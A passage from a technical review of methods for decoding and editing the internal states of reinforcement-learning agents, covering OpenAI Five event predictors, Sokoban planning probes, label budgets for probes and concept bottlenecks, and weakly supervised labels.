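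Roy and colleagues say that DaxDucks suited the method because a complete message needs only four facts. In a richer environment, no short message could replace the whole memory. If the reset were to a more recent state, the message would need to contain only what had changed, but they did not test this. CST-RL may also have done well because accurate messages earned the most reward. In a task where a misleading message helped the agent just as much, reward alone would not keep the messages faithful. CST-PD is less exposed to this problem because it trains the agent to reproduce its own behaviour. They had the least success with CST-MR, and rebuilding the latent state may be impractical when it is very large or changes in length, as it can in a transformer.

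They also left open how the method works with few labels, or in situations the labels never covered. The messages describe only what the agent believes about the world, such as where a tag is. A full explanation of why it acted would also include its goals and plans.

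## Decoding plans and future events

A decoder can also predict what an agent will do, such as which room it will enter or which box it will push. Such predictions could warn people before the agent does something harmful. They may also show that the agent has a plan, but predicting behaviour is much easier than showing that the prediction came from a plan.

### Labels from hindsight

Experimenters get these labels from what the agent did later in the recording. If the agent enters the red room at step 80 without visiting another room first, every earlier step gets the label "red room next". A log of the agent's movements is enough to produce the labels, so nobody has to judge what the agent intended. However, a label for the agent's next move may become wrong if the agent changes, while the red cube's recorded position remains correct.

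A decoder can often forecast behaviour without reading a plan. Suppose the agent earns a point for touching the red cube, and the cube is three metres ahead. A decoder can find the cube's position in the latent state and predict that the agent will touch it, because it learned in training that this agent walks to cubes it can see. The prediction would be just as accurate for an agent that chose each step separately and represented nothing about the next one. As with the threat to the queen in the chess example, the decoder works out the agent's future itself instead of reading it from the latent state.

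Comparing decoders trained on the agent's internal state with decoders trained on the raw observation helps, but it can't establish whether the agent has a plan. If the whole game is visible and the game and the agent are both deterministic, the current position (or the whole history, for an agent with memory) determines everything that follows, so a plan can only make the agent's future easier to decode.

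### OpenAI Five

OpenAI trained the first prominent decoders of this kind in 2019, for the agent that beat the Dota 2 world champions that April. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent as a network of about 159 million weights, built around an LSTM with 4,096 units. Five copies controlled the five characters on a team. Each copy had its own latent state and chose an action about 7.5 times a second, in games of around 45 minutes.

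*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* describes how small neural networks learned to predict future events from the LSTM's state. OpenAI's training system processed games in slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, without waiting for the games to finish. The events recorded in a slice were therefore not enough to label whether a tower would fall a minute later.

The solution was to make the label fade with distance from the event. Let $x_t$ be 1 if a milestone, such as the destruction of a tower, happens on the next step, and 0 otherwise. The label is

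$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \tfrac{1}{900}.$$

It is 1 just before the event and shrinks slightly with each step further back. If the decay applies once per action, the label is about 0.61 a minute before the event. At the end of a slice, where the next label is missing, the decoder's own prediction takes its place. For example, suppose a tower falls 150 steps after the slice ends. A good decoder predicts about 0.85 at the boundary, so the label 100 steps before the boundary is $0.85 \times \gamma^{100}$, or 0.76, almost exactly what hindsight would have given. Early in training the boundary predictions are poor, and accurate labels spread backwards from slices that contain the event. For rewards such as gold and kills, the labels add up instead:

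$$y_t = \gamma\, y_{t+1} + x_t .$$

The milestone label mixes time with probability, so an output of 0.61 could mean either a certain attack in a minute or a 61% chance of an attack right now.

Besides kills, deaths, destinations and attacks, the decoders predicted each character's future gold and wealth rank within the team, the buildings the enemy would destroy and the probability of winning. In 1,000 games the agent played against itself, predictions of the team's own objectives were best for version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving up to version 56,000. The paper reports evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against the champions, the decoder predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In the other game, it predicted an attack on the enemy base but stopped predicting it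 when an enemy character arrived to defend.

These results are good forecasts but weak evidence of plans. The decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy. They never received the latent states of the enemy's networks, where the enemy's intentions were, so they must have made these predictions from the situation. They could have predicted the team's own attacks in the same way, since five characters walking towards a tower will probably attack it. The dropped prediction may mean that the agent abandoned a plan, or only that the defender's arrival made an attack less likely. The paper does not compare the decoders with ones trained on the observations alone, or test whether changing the LSTM's state changes the target of an attack.

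### Predicting the next five moves

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares agents that plan in different ways. The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push, such as into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Two of the agents plan explicitly. MuZero uses a learned world model to search through possible futures before each move, and Thinker learns how to use such a model. The third, DRC, has no world model, but it plays better with extra time to compute, which suggests some kind of internal planning. Chung and colleagues classed the fourth, IMPALA, a standard network without memory, as non-planning.

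For each agent, a predictor was trained on up to 50,000 recorded steps to predict the next five actions, and an answer counted as correct only if all five were right. Given only the current position and action, the predictor for MuZero was right 40% of the time. When it also received the future that MuZero had explored most in its search, accuracy rose to 87%. If errors on the five actions were independent, this would mean a rise from about 83% to 97% per action. The gain for Thinker was similar. MuZero's plan is already a list of positions and actions, so the predictor has little decoding to do. The predictor can still be wrong, because MuZero searches again before every move and may choose a different route.

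The latent states of DRC and IMPALA improved the predictions only moderately. They may have helped because they contain plans, or just because they describe the position in a form that is easier to learn from, according to Chung and colleagues. The gain for IMPALA makes the second explanation plausible, since Chung and colleagues did not expect that agent to plan.

Another method in the same study reads no latent state. It runs DRC and IMPALA five steps ahead in a learned simulation of the game and gives the result to the predictor. This predicted actions even better than the explicit plans did, because the simulation was nearly perfect. When the world models were less accurate, predictions from explicit plans generally lost less accuracy than predictions from simulation. An experimenter who only wants to know what an agent will do may therefore be better off simulating it, if a good simulation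 is available. The method's success also confirms that being able to predict an agent's actions accurately is no evidence that the agent has a plan.

### Arrows on a Sokoban board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set out to decide between the two explanations for DRC. They first set three conditions for saying that an agent plans. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

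DRC is well suited to probing because its latent state has the same layout as the board. The agent has three layers, and each holds 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight grid. The network updates all three layers three times before each move; each update is a tick. Bush and colleagues trained their agent on 250 million steps of play.

They guessed that a plan would consist of facts about single squares, and defined two concepts:

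- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. For example, if the agent pushes a box right from a square at step 5 and another box down from it at step 12, the square's push label is "right" before step 5, "down" from then until step 12, and "never" afterwards. Drawing the decoded directions as arrows gives a map of the routes the agent and the boxes will take.

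Bush and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 for testing, and fitted linear probes of two sizes to each layer. The smaller probe read only the 32 numbers at the square it was classifying. With five possible labels, it had $32 \times 5 = 160$ weights. The larger probe also read the eight surrounding squares and had 1,440 weights. Most squares have the label "never", so the team scored the probes by macro F1.

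The probes on the agent's state scored far higher than the same kind of probes on the raw observation. Adding the surrounding squares barely improved the state probes but helped the observation probes considerably. The agent therefore seems to store each square's direction at that square.

The comparison is less demanding than it looks, because the small probe on the observation receives only seven numbers describing a single square. It gets no information about the walls, boxes and targets elsewhere, so it has almost nothing to predict from. The agent's state at the same square may contain information from the whole board, because every tick passes information between neighbouring squares. The result shows that the agent has gathered what is needed to predict the push and stored it in a simple form. However, the probe on the agent's state might also have scored highly if that state contained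 only useful clues, such as the direction of the nearest free target.

### How the routes form and change

Decoding the same position after every tick gives better evidence of a plan. The arrows usually join into routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow over time, and several can grow within one tick. Some extend forward from a box and others backward from a target until they meet. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it suits Sokoban because both ends of each route are visible from the start.

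The decoded routes also change. In one example, the first route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other examples, two boxes had routes to the same target, and one route later moved to a different target. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a route during an episode, the arrows changed to a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows only sometimes changed.

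In the most striking examples, the probes decoded routes from boxes to targets on boards without an agent, although in some cases the routes later faded. No box on such a board would ever move, so the correct label for every square was "never". This makes the routes hard to explain as a forecast of behaviour.

Bush and colleagues also measured how the probes' scores changed when they made the agent wait five steps before its first move. Over the 15 extra ticks, the macro F1 for both concepts rose steadily. This fits a plan that improves with time, but almost any computation that spreads information across the board would produce a similar rise. More specific evidence came from puzzles where the obvious first push blocked a corridor with another box at the far end. The agent needed more waiting when the corridor was longer. It solved at least half of the puzzles with the shortest corridors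 without waiting, but needed three extra steps to solve that many when the corridor was 14 squares long. In the longest corridors, the decoded route grew backwards from the far end, and the first move changed once the route reached the entrance.

These examples are good evidence that the agent forms routes, but weaker evidence that it evaluates them. Bush and colleagues designed many of the boards by hand and chose examples that showed each pattern clearly, so these examples don't show how often the agent corrects a bad route. The network might also have abandoned a route because another was stronger, without representing what was wrong with the first.

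Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design for two billion steps and found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. These circles mostly came at the beginning of a puzzle, when a mistake does the most harm. The decoded plans were worse than usual when a circle began, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at matched moments in other episodes. They then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at the matched moments. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to gain time to plan.

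### Changing the planned route

Bush and colleagues tested the third condition by editing the plan. To make the agent represent a direction at a square, they added the probe's weights for that direction to the 32 numbers stored there.

Each test puzzle had a short route and a long one. In one set of puzzles, the agent had to walk to the region with the boxes, and in the other it had to push a box to its target. The intervention added the "never" vector along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the vector for the direction leading into it. It succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route, which it would normally avoid. The control used random vectors of a similar length. Each figure is an average over five probes, tested on 200 puzzles of each kind.

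| Route edited | Layer | Trained probes | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's walk | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's walk | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's walk | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better throughout, but random vectors also diverted the walking agent about 30% of the time. In the third layer, the random vectors' success rate averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 38 points, so at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the puzzles. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to stop the agent from taking it, whatever the disturbance represents. The clearest result is therefore the one for the box's path in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

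After an edit, the probes usually decoded the long route. This result is uninformative at the edited squares, because the experimenters had just added the vectors that the probes detect. But they had not edited the squares further along the route, so the network itself must have produced the arrows decoded there by extending the route from the altered start.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult puzzles from a standard collection. They made the smallest change that raised the probe's output for the new direction to a chosen level, and set the outputs for the other directions to zero, instead of always adding the same vector. Their box probe had an F1 score of 86.4% and predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing its output changed the box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases on average. In many of the failures, the new direction would have trapped the box.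 The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box.

The failures could mean that the network rejected moves with bad consequences, which would be evidence of evaluation. But Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square, so the rest of the latent state still described the old plan. They suggest that this contradiction may have disrupted the network.

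Their results for the probe of the agent's own movements seem to conflict with those of Bush and colleagues. The probe had an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits worked in only 7.1% of cases on average and 20.7% under the more generous count. The choice of puzzles probably explains the difference. Bush and colleagues edited the agent's route while it was walking to the boxes. On ordinary puzzles, the agent spends much of its time pushing boxes, when its movements follow from the plan for the box.

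### From the probe to the circuit

A probe shows where a network stores a plan, but not how the network builds it. To study how plans are built, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of a DRC network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 of these channels hold parts of the plan. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number at a square means that a box there will move right. An experimenter who knows what each channel represents can read the plan without training a probe.

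The network's first layers begin the plan by marking a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent. Other weights then extend each route one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target. These weights favour straight lines, so a route turns mainly when it cannot continue straight ahead. Walls produce negative numbers. When a route runs into a wall, the same weights carry the negative number back along the route, erasing the route so that another can replace it. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

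This confirmed the bidirectional search that Bush and colleagues had inferred from pictures, and it explained how the network discards bad routes. In one puzzle, the network extended a route from the target until it hit a wall, then retracted it and extended it in another direction. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall and failed to find the correct one.

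They also tested whether the agent needs these channels by erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute it from the current observation. This lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels.

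The analysis found that the earlier probes had put some of their weight on channels that only correlated with the plan, which made them less effective for editing it. Direct edits to the agent-movement channels redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits made with the earlier probe. For boxes, the improvement was small, from 82.5% to 86.3%, and within the margins of error.

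Two boxes sometimes have to pass through the same square at different times and in different directions. The original push label covers only the first of these moves, so a probe that predicts this label is not trained to detect the second. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network holds the second move in separate long-term channels until the first is over, then passes it to the short-term channels.

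The 2025 analysis found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them, so the network does more than improve a single plan. This is the most important correction to the 2024 work of Taufeeque and colleagues, who had looked for a probe that could read how good each plan was and failed to find one. They had concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

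But the network does not seem to score whole plans. Each step costs the agent 0.1 points, yet the strength of a route does not reflect its length. Shorter routes usually win because they reach the box sooner and then suppress their rivals. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network evaluates routes in the sense that it rejects impossible ones and settles conflicts between the rest. A chess program that estimates the outcome of each line of play clearly does more, and whether the network satisfies the second condition depends on how much prediction "evaluate" requires.

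The finding comes from an agent unusually well suited to this kind of decoding, because a Sokoban plan can be drawn as arrows on the board and DRC keeps a separate set of numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without memory, and preliminary probing results from a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a typical agent in a typical environment learns to plan.

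The test would be much harder to run on OpenAI Five. Its LSTM units have no built-in map of the game, and an attack depends on five latent states at once, so an experimenter might have to edit all five to redirect it.

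## How many labels are needed

The labels for the Sokoban probes came from a log of the agent's moves, so nobody had to label anything by hand. When people have to do the labelling, the number of labels needed can determine whether a decoder is practical. That number depends on what the labels are for. An experimenter reading a frozen agent needs enough labels to fit and test one decoder. Training an agent to be readable requires labelling situations while the agent's behaviour is still changing, and too few labels can harm both the agent and the readout.

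### Labels for reading a frozen agent

Suppose a fact $y$ is a weighted sum of the latent state's $d$ numbers plus noise, $y = w^\top m + \varepsilon$, with every average equal to zero. The noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and stands for whatever a linear probe could not predict even with unlimited labels. If the rows of a matrix $M$ are the $n$ labelled latent states, least squares misses the right weights by

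$$\hat w - w = (M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top \varepsilon .$$

On a new latent state, this adds an average squared error of $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{tr}\!\big[\Sigma (M^\top M)^{-1}\big]$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the latent states. For independent Gaussian states, the average of $(M^\top M)^{-1}$ is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-d-1)$, which gives

$$\frac{\text{excess error}}{\sigma^2} = \frac{d}{n-d-1}.$$

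The table applies this to a latent state of 256 numbers. The last column assumes that a probe with unlimited labels would reach an $R^2$ of 0.90.

| Independent labels | Excess error, relative to the noise | Expected $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.95 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| 3,000 | 0.093 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.90 |

With 300 labels, an experimenter could easily conclude that the agent barely represents the fact. To keep the excess below a tenth of the noise, the probe needs about 11 labels for each number in the latent state, or roughly 2,800 here. At five seconds per label, a person would finish in about four hours. A probe on one layer of AlphaZero, which has 16,384 numbers, would need about 180,000 labels.

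Real latent states are not Gaussian, so these figures are only a guide. They also depend on how cleanly the agent stores the fact. If the fact were an exact linear function of the latent state, the noise would be zero and 256 labels would be enough to find the weights.

Testing the probe takes labels too. If the probe is right 90% of the time, 100 independent test frames give its accuracy to within about 6 percentage points, and 1,000 give it to within about 2.

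### Frames that repeat each other

All of these figures assume independent labels, and successive frames of an episode are nearly copies. If frames $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $r^k$, the variance of an average over $n$ frames is larger than for independent frames by the factor

$$1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1} r^k = \frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

The $n$ frames are therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

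independent ones. With $r = 0.98$, 10,000 frames count as about 100. This applies directly to a test accuracy, which is an average. For the weights of a probe, the relevant correlation is approximately that of the latent state multiplied by that of the noise. If both are 0.98, the product is 0.96 and the 10,000 frames count as about 200. Both figures are below 256, the number of weights to be found.

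For facts that stay fixed during an episode, the number of episodes matters far more than the number of frames. The red cube, for example, does not move during an episode, so 900 labelled frames from one episode contain a single position on the floor.

Spreading the labels out recovers most of the loss. Frames 100 steps apart have a correlation of only 0.13, so labeling every hundredth of the 10,000 frames gives 100 labels that count as about 77 independent ones. That is about three quarters of the information from labeling every frame, for 1% of the work. An experimenter who can make 10,000 labels should spread them over a million frames, where they would count as about 7,700.

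Regularisation helps in a different way, by reducing the number of weights that the labels have to determine. In ridge regression, a direction in which the latent state has variance $s_j$ counts as only a fraction of a weight, and the total is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j \frac{s_j}{s_j + \lambda/n}.$$

Suppose the latent state has variance 1 in 20 directions and 0.0001 in the other 236. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the 256 directions count as about 22. At 500 labels, the excess error from fitting falls from 1.05 to about 0.04 times the noise. But the probe loses almost anything the agent stores in the 236 low-variance directions, possibly including information about a small ball.

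Using a smaller probe involves a similar trade-off. An experimenter can find the 20 directions with the most variance from unlabelled recordings, and fitting a probe to only those directions takes about 220 labels by the same rule. The smaller Sokoban probe had only 160 weights because it used the same ones for every square, which also meant that each board position supplied 64 labelled examples.

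### What published studies used

The label budgets of the main studies of frozen agents and world models are far larger than most of these figures.

| Study | What the decoders predicted | Labelled data for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Ball, paddle and score in two Atari games | About 8,000 frames per game |
| Anand and colleagues | Variables in 22 Atari games | 35,000 frames |
| *Understanding the limits of latent world models* | Positions and speeds in control tasks | Up to 80,000 frames from 800 episodes |
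| McGrath and colleagues | Chess concepts in AlphaZero | Up to 100,000 positions per concept |
| Hammersborg and Strümke | Four concepts in small chess agents | 500,000 positions per concept, including any held out for testing |
| Bush and colleagues | Planned moves in Sokoban | Every square of every position in 3,000 episodes |
| *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* | State of the simulator | About 1.2 million pairs |

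A program supplied the labels in every case, so the experimenters had little reason to use fewer. The label counts in the table reflect what was convenient and may be many times what was needed. They can also overstate the amount of evidence, since 80,000 frames from 800 episodes provide much less information than 80,000 separate scenes. The AlphaZero positions are probably closer to independent because they came from 100,000 games.

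Most of these studies give scores for only one training size, so they don't show whether a tenth of the labels would have done as well. Two studies of language models varied the number. Karvonen and colleagues compared 400,000 training examples with a million, and Voita and Titov calculated a code length from a probe's performance on successively larger sets of labels. Anyone who has stored the latent states can do the same by refitting the probe on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels. If the score on held-out episodes is still rising at 2,000, a low score may only mean there were too few labels.

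### Training an agent to be readable

The usual way to make an agent readable during training is to add a term to its objective:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda_C L_C(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and $L_C$ penalises wrong predictions of the labelled facts. $\lambda_C$ sets how much this penalty counts.

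What the extra term achieves depends on where the predictions sit in the network. In auxiliary prediction, they are a side output. The gradient of $L_C$ shapes the latent state, but the policy can use or ignore what the decoder reads. Das and colleagues' agent trained on question-answering gradients was of this kind. In a concept bottleneck, one part of the network, $g$, turns the observation $s$ into concepts, and another part, $f$, chooses the action from the concepts alone:

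$$\pi(s) = f(g(s)).$$

Changing a predicted concept changes the input to the decision, so the readout has a causal role by design. The agent cannot use any fact missing from the list of concepts.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) used bottlenecks to study teams. Overwriting an agent's beliefs about its teammates lowered the reward of teams that coordinated, which distinguished them from agents that acted independently. In Capture the Flag, one agent played worse only when the experimenter overwrote its concepts for an attacking opponent and its home flag, which identified it as the defender.

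A softer bottleneck lets the policy use information that nobody labelled. In *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Lanier, Xu and colleagues gave the policy a predicted state and $K$ extra numbers trained by reward alone. They tested this on six simple image-based control tasks. With $K = 0$, the agents usually learned faster than agents trained on reward alone. The exception was Mountain Car, where they did noticeably worse and adding two extra numbers helped. Each extra number also lets the policy bypass the labelled state, and Lanier and colleagues accept that the explanation weakens as $K$ grows.

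They also claim that agents trained without labels have entirely uninterpretable latent states, but their evidence does not support this. On Acrobot, a two-jointed swinging arm, the bottleneck's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.78, compared with 16,260 for the ordinary agent's latent state. A fitted probe could do far better than 16,260 by always predicting the average, so they must have compared the raw latent values with the true state without fitting a decoder. The comparison shows only that the unlabelled latent state does not happen to be in the simulator's units.

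This method requires a label for the true state at every training step, which is easy to get from a simulator but impractical from a human labeller.

### Choosing which states to label

*LICORICE* addresses this problem for concept bottlenecks. Its training runs in several rounds and divides the labelling budget equally among them. Each round has the following steps:

1. The current policy plays, and the method keeps each state it visits with a probability of 2% or 10%, depending on the environment. This spreads out the candidates, as in labelling every hundredth frame. It collects four to ten times as many candidates as it can afford to label.
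2. Five separate concept models train on the labels gathered so far, and the method requests labels for the candidates on which they disagree most. It repeats this in small batches, retraining the five models each time.
3. The agent's own concept network $g$ trains on all the labels.
4. With $g$ frozen, the policy part $f$ trains on reward, using PPO. The improved policy then supplies the candidates for the next round.

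For a concept with a fixed set of values, the disagreement among $N$ models is

$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_c \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tilde g_i(s)=c\big],$$

where the bracket is 1 if model $i$ predicts value $c$ and 0 otherwise. If three of five models predict that a door is open and two that it is closed, the disagreement is 0.4. For continuous quantities, the method uses the variance of the five predictions.

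The rounds matter because an untrained agent rarely gets far. Using all the labels at the start would leave almost none for situations that only a competent player reaches. In the two Atari games, the last round also trains a new policy part from scratch, with a penalty for deviating from the previous policy, so that the labelled states remain relevant.

The tests covered five environments: PixelCartPole (balancing a pole), DoorKey (finding a key and opening a door), DynamicObstacles (avoiding two moving balls), and the Atari games Boxing and Pong. The three comparison methods used the same number of labels, but one labeled the first states encountered, one labeled states chosen by disagreement at the start of training, and one labeled random states. The table includes only the random method, which was the best of the three in some environments and close to the best in the others. Reward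 is a fraction of what an agent given the true concepts earned. Concept error is the share of wrong predictions, except in PixelCartPole, where it is mean squared error.

| Environment | Labelled states | Reward | Reward, random states | Reward, GPT-4o labels | Concept error | Error, random states | Error, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
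| DoorKey | 300 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

An earlier method that labelled every state needed 1 to 15 million labels to reach the same rewards, but its concept error was almost zero in every environment, including Pong.

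These budgets count states, and each labelled state needs an answer for every concept. DoorKey has 12 concepts, so its 300 states need 3,600 answers, or five hours of work at five seconds each. Pong's 5,000 states need 35,000 answers, or about 49 hours. Some of Pong's concepts, such as the rate at which the paddle's acceleration changes, would be nearly impossible to judge by eye. The "human" labels in these tests came from the simulators and from game memory, so the results assume a labeller who never makes a mistake.

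The scores at smaller budgets are a rare measurement of how performance depends on the number of labels, but the number of rounds changed too. In PixelCartPole, the reward was 0.28 with 300 labels and one round, 0.77 with 400 labels and three rounds, and 1.00 with 500 labels and four rounds. The number of rounds was chosen at each budget for the best combination of reward and concept error. With 500 labels in a single round, the reward was 0.53, so much of the improvement came from spreading the labels over more rounds. Measuring concept error to choose the number of rounds also takes extra labels, which are not included in the budget.

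When the researchers removed one component at a time, the largest loss came from a different component in each of the simpler environments. Without spread-out sampling, the reward in DoorKey fell to 0.78 and the labelled states became much more alike. Without choosing states by disagreement, the average reward in DynamicObstacles fell to 0.58. The second result is weak evidence for choosing by disagreement, because the concept error was still 0.00 and the standard deviation over five runs was 0.53. Some runs apparently failed to learn a good policy even though their concepts were correct.

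An agent can play well even when many of its concept predictions are wrong. In Pong, the agent trained with 1,000 labels earned 99% of the best reward, but 65% of its concept predictions were wrong. Many of the errors may have been tiny, since the ball's position has dozens of possible values and only an exact match counted as correct. The policy also trains on predicted concepts, so it can learn to compensate for consistent mistakes. In either case, a person reading the bottleneck would get wrong values most of the time and could not tell this from the game score.

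The policies respond to their concepts. When the researchers randomly corrupted the concept predictions, the reward fell, and it recovered as they restored the true values one concept at a time. In two DoorKey examples, correcting only the prediction of whether the door was open corrected the agent's action.

### Automatic labels

In the GPT-4o columns, a vision-language model from 2024 supplied the labels. It labeled tolerably well in the two grid environments and badly elsewhere. In PixelCartPole, it could estimate the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds. Even in DoorKey, it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open. Newer models may well label better, but their labels would also need to be checked against true values.

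The trained network learned these mistakes. In DoorKey, GPT-4o was wrong about 30% of the concepts, and the network trained on its labels was wrong about 31%. A network can become more accurate than its labeller because random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. This did not happen here, which suggests that GPT-4o tended to make the same mistakes on similar images, although 300 labels may also have been too few for random mistakes to cancel out. More labels would not correct repeated mistakes. In DynamicObstacles, 300 GPT-4o labels produced the same concept error as 200.

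### Asking the agent for its goal less often

*Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni, 2020) simply used fewer labels. It trained agents in a grid world to follow instructions such as "go to the green ball before go to the green box". A linear probe on the latent state predicted which object the agent was currently meant to reach, and the probe's gradient was also used to train the agent. This is auxiliary prediction, since the policy did not have to use the probe's output.

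To test the effect of the goal labels, the researchers froze the trained agents, recorded their latent states and fitted a new probe for each agent. The new probes were more accurate on agents trained with the labels than on those trained without them, at every level of difficulty. On the two simplest levels, both kinds of agent always or almost always succeeded. On a harder level with repeated visits, agents trained with the labels succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the others.

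Van der Meer and colleagues then limited the labels to three per episode, instead of one at every step. The new probe was less accurate on these agents than on the fully labelled ones, but more accurate than on agents trained without labels. The agents' success on the training levels did not change. A trained agent finished these levels in about 11 steps, so three labels per episode is still about a quarter of the full number. The researchers do not report the total number of labels, so the result cannot be compared with the numbers of labels used for concept bottlenecks.

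Their labels also describe the instruction more than the agent. A script marked the next unvisited object as the current goal, even if the agent was confused and heading elsewhere. A probe trained on these labels learns what the agent should be pursuing, which matches what it is pursuing only when it follows instructions well.

### Weaker labels

Labels can also take less effort to collect because each one contains less information. People find it easier to compare two images than to measure a position. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) uses questions such as which of two images shows a door opened wider. It trains an image encoder on the answers, then uses the encoder's output to set goals for a simulated robot arm and to reward progress towards them.

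The researchers measured the correlation between the encoder's outputs and the true values as they added comparisons. In a scene with three objects and changing light, the correlation for one object's horizontal position was 0.44 with 128 comparisons, 0.86 with 1,024 and 0.93 with 4,096. About 1,024 comparisons were generally enough for good performance on the robot tasks. For the height of an object that the arm could lift, however, the correlation with 1,024 comparisons was only 0.69. People also labelled about 1,000 images of a real robot with five blocks, and most of the correlations there were between 0.6 and 0.75.

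Each comparison gives at most one bit about each quantity, while an exact label that identifies one of 256 equally likely positions gives eight. So 1,024 comparisons contain no more information about a position than 128 exact labels. Comparisons also do not determine the scale, because stretching all the positions while keeping their order would not change any answer. A decoder that outputs positions in centimetres therefore also needs a few exact measurements.

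Sensors often give a range instead of an exact value. In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) used such ranges to train world models for three simulated vehicles and control tasks. For each quantity, they placed an interval at random around the true value, drew 50 samples from it and trained part of the latent state to match the samples' average. They also supplied the equations of motion, leaving only parameters such as a pole's mass to be learned. The models predicted 30 steps ahead more accurately than the alternatives.

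Mao and colleagues describe this supervision as strictly weaker than training on noisy labels. However, the training loss uses only the average of the 50 samples, which is itself a noisy label. If the interval covers 10% of a quantity's range, the typical error of that average is about 3% of the range. These errors are equally likely in both directions, so they cancel over many examples. A consistent bias, such as that of a GPS receiver that always reads two metres too far east, would not cancel, and the model would learn it. The method also reduces only the label quality required, not the number of labels, since the training data contained 60,000 trajectories of at least 50 steps each, or over three million labelled moments.

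### Why some labels are unavoidable

Using no labels at all would require a network to discover the meaningful quantities by itself. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their theorem concerns images produced by several independent factors, such as an object's position and colour. For any representation that stores each factor separately, infinitely many others mix all the factors together and fit the images equally well.

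The red cube shows why. Let its two floor coordinates $x$ and $y$ be independent, each with a Gaussian distribution of variance 1, and define

$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}.$$

Then $u$ and $v$ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. A network that stores $u$ and $v$ can convert them back and draw the same images with the same probabilities, so it is impossible to determine from any number of unlabelled images which pair the network should have used. For other distributions, the proof first transforms each factor into a Gaussian, mixes the Gaussians in this way and transforms the result back.

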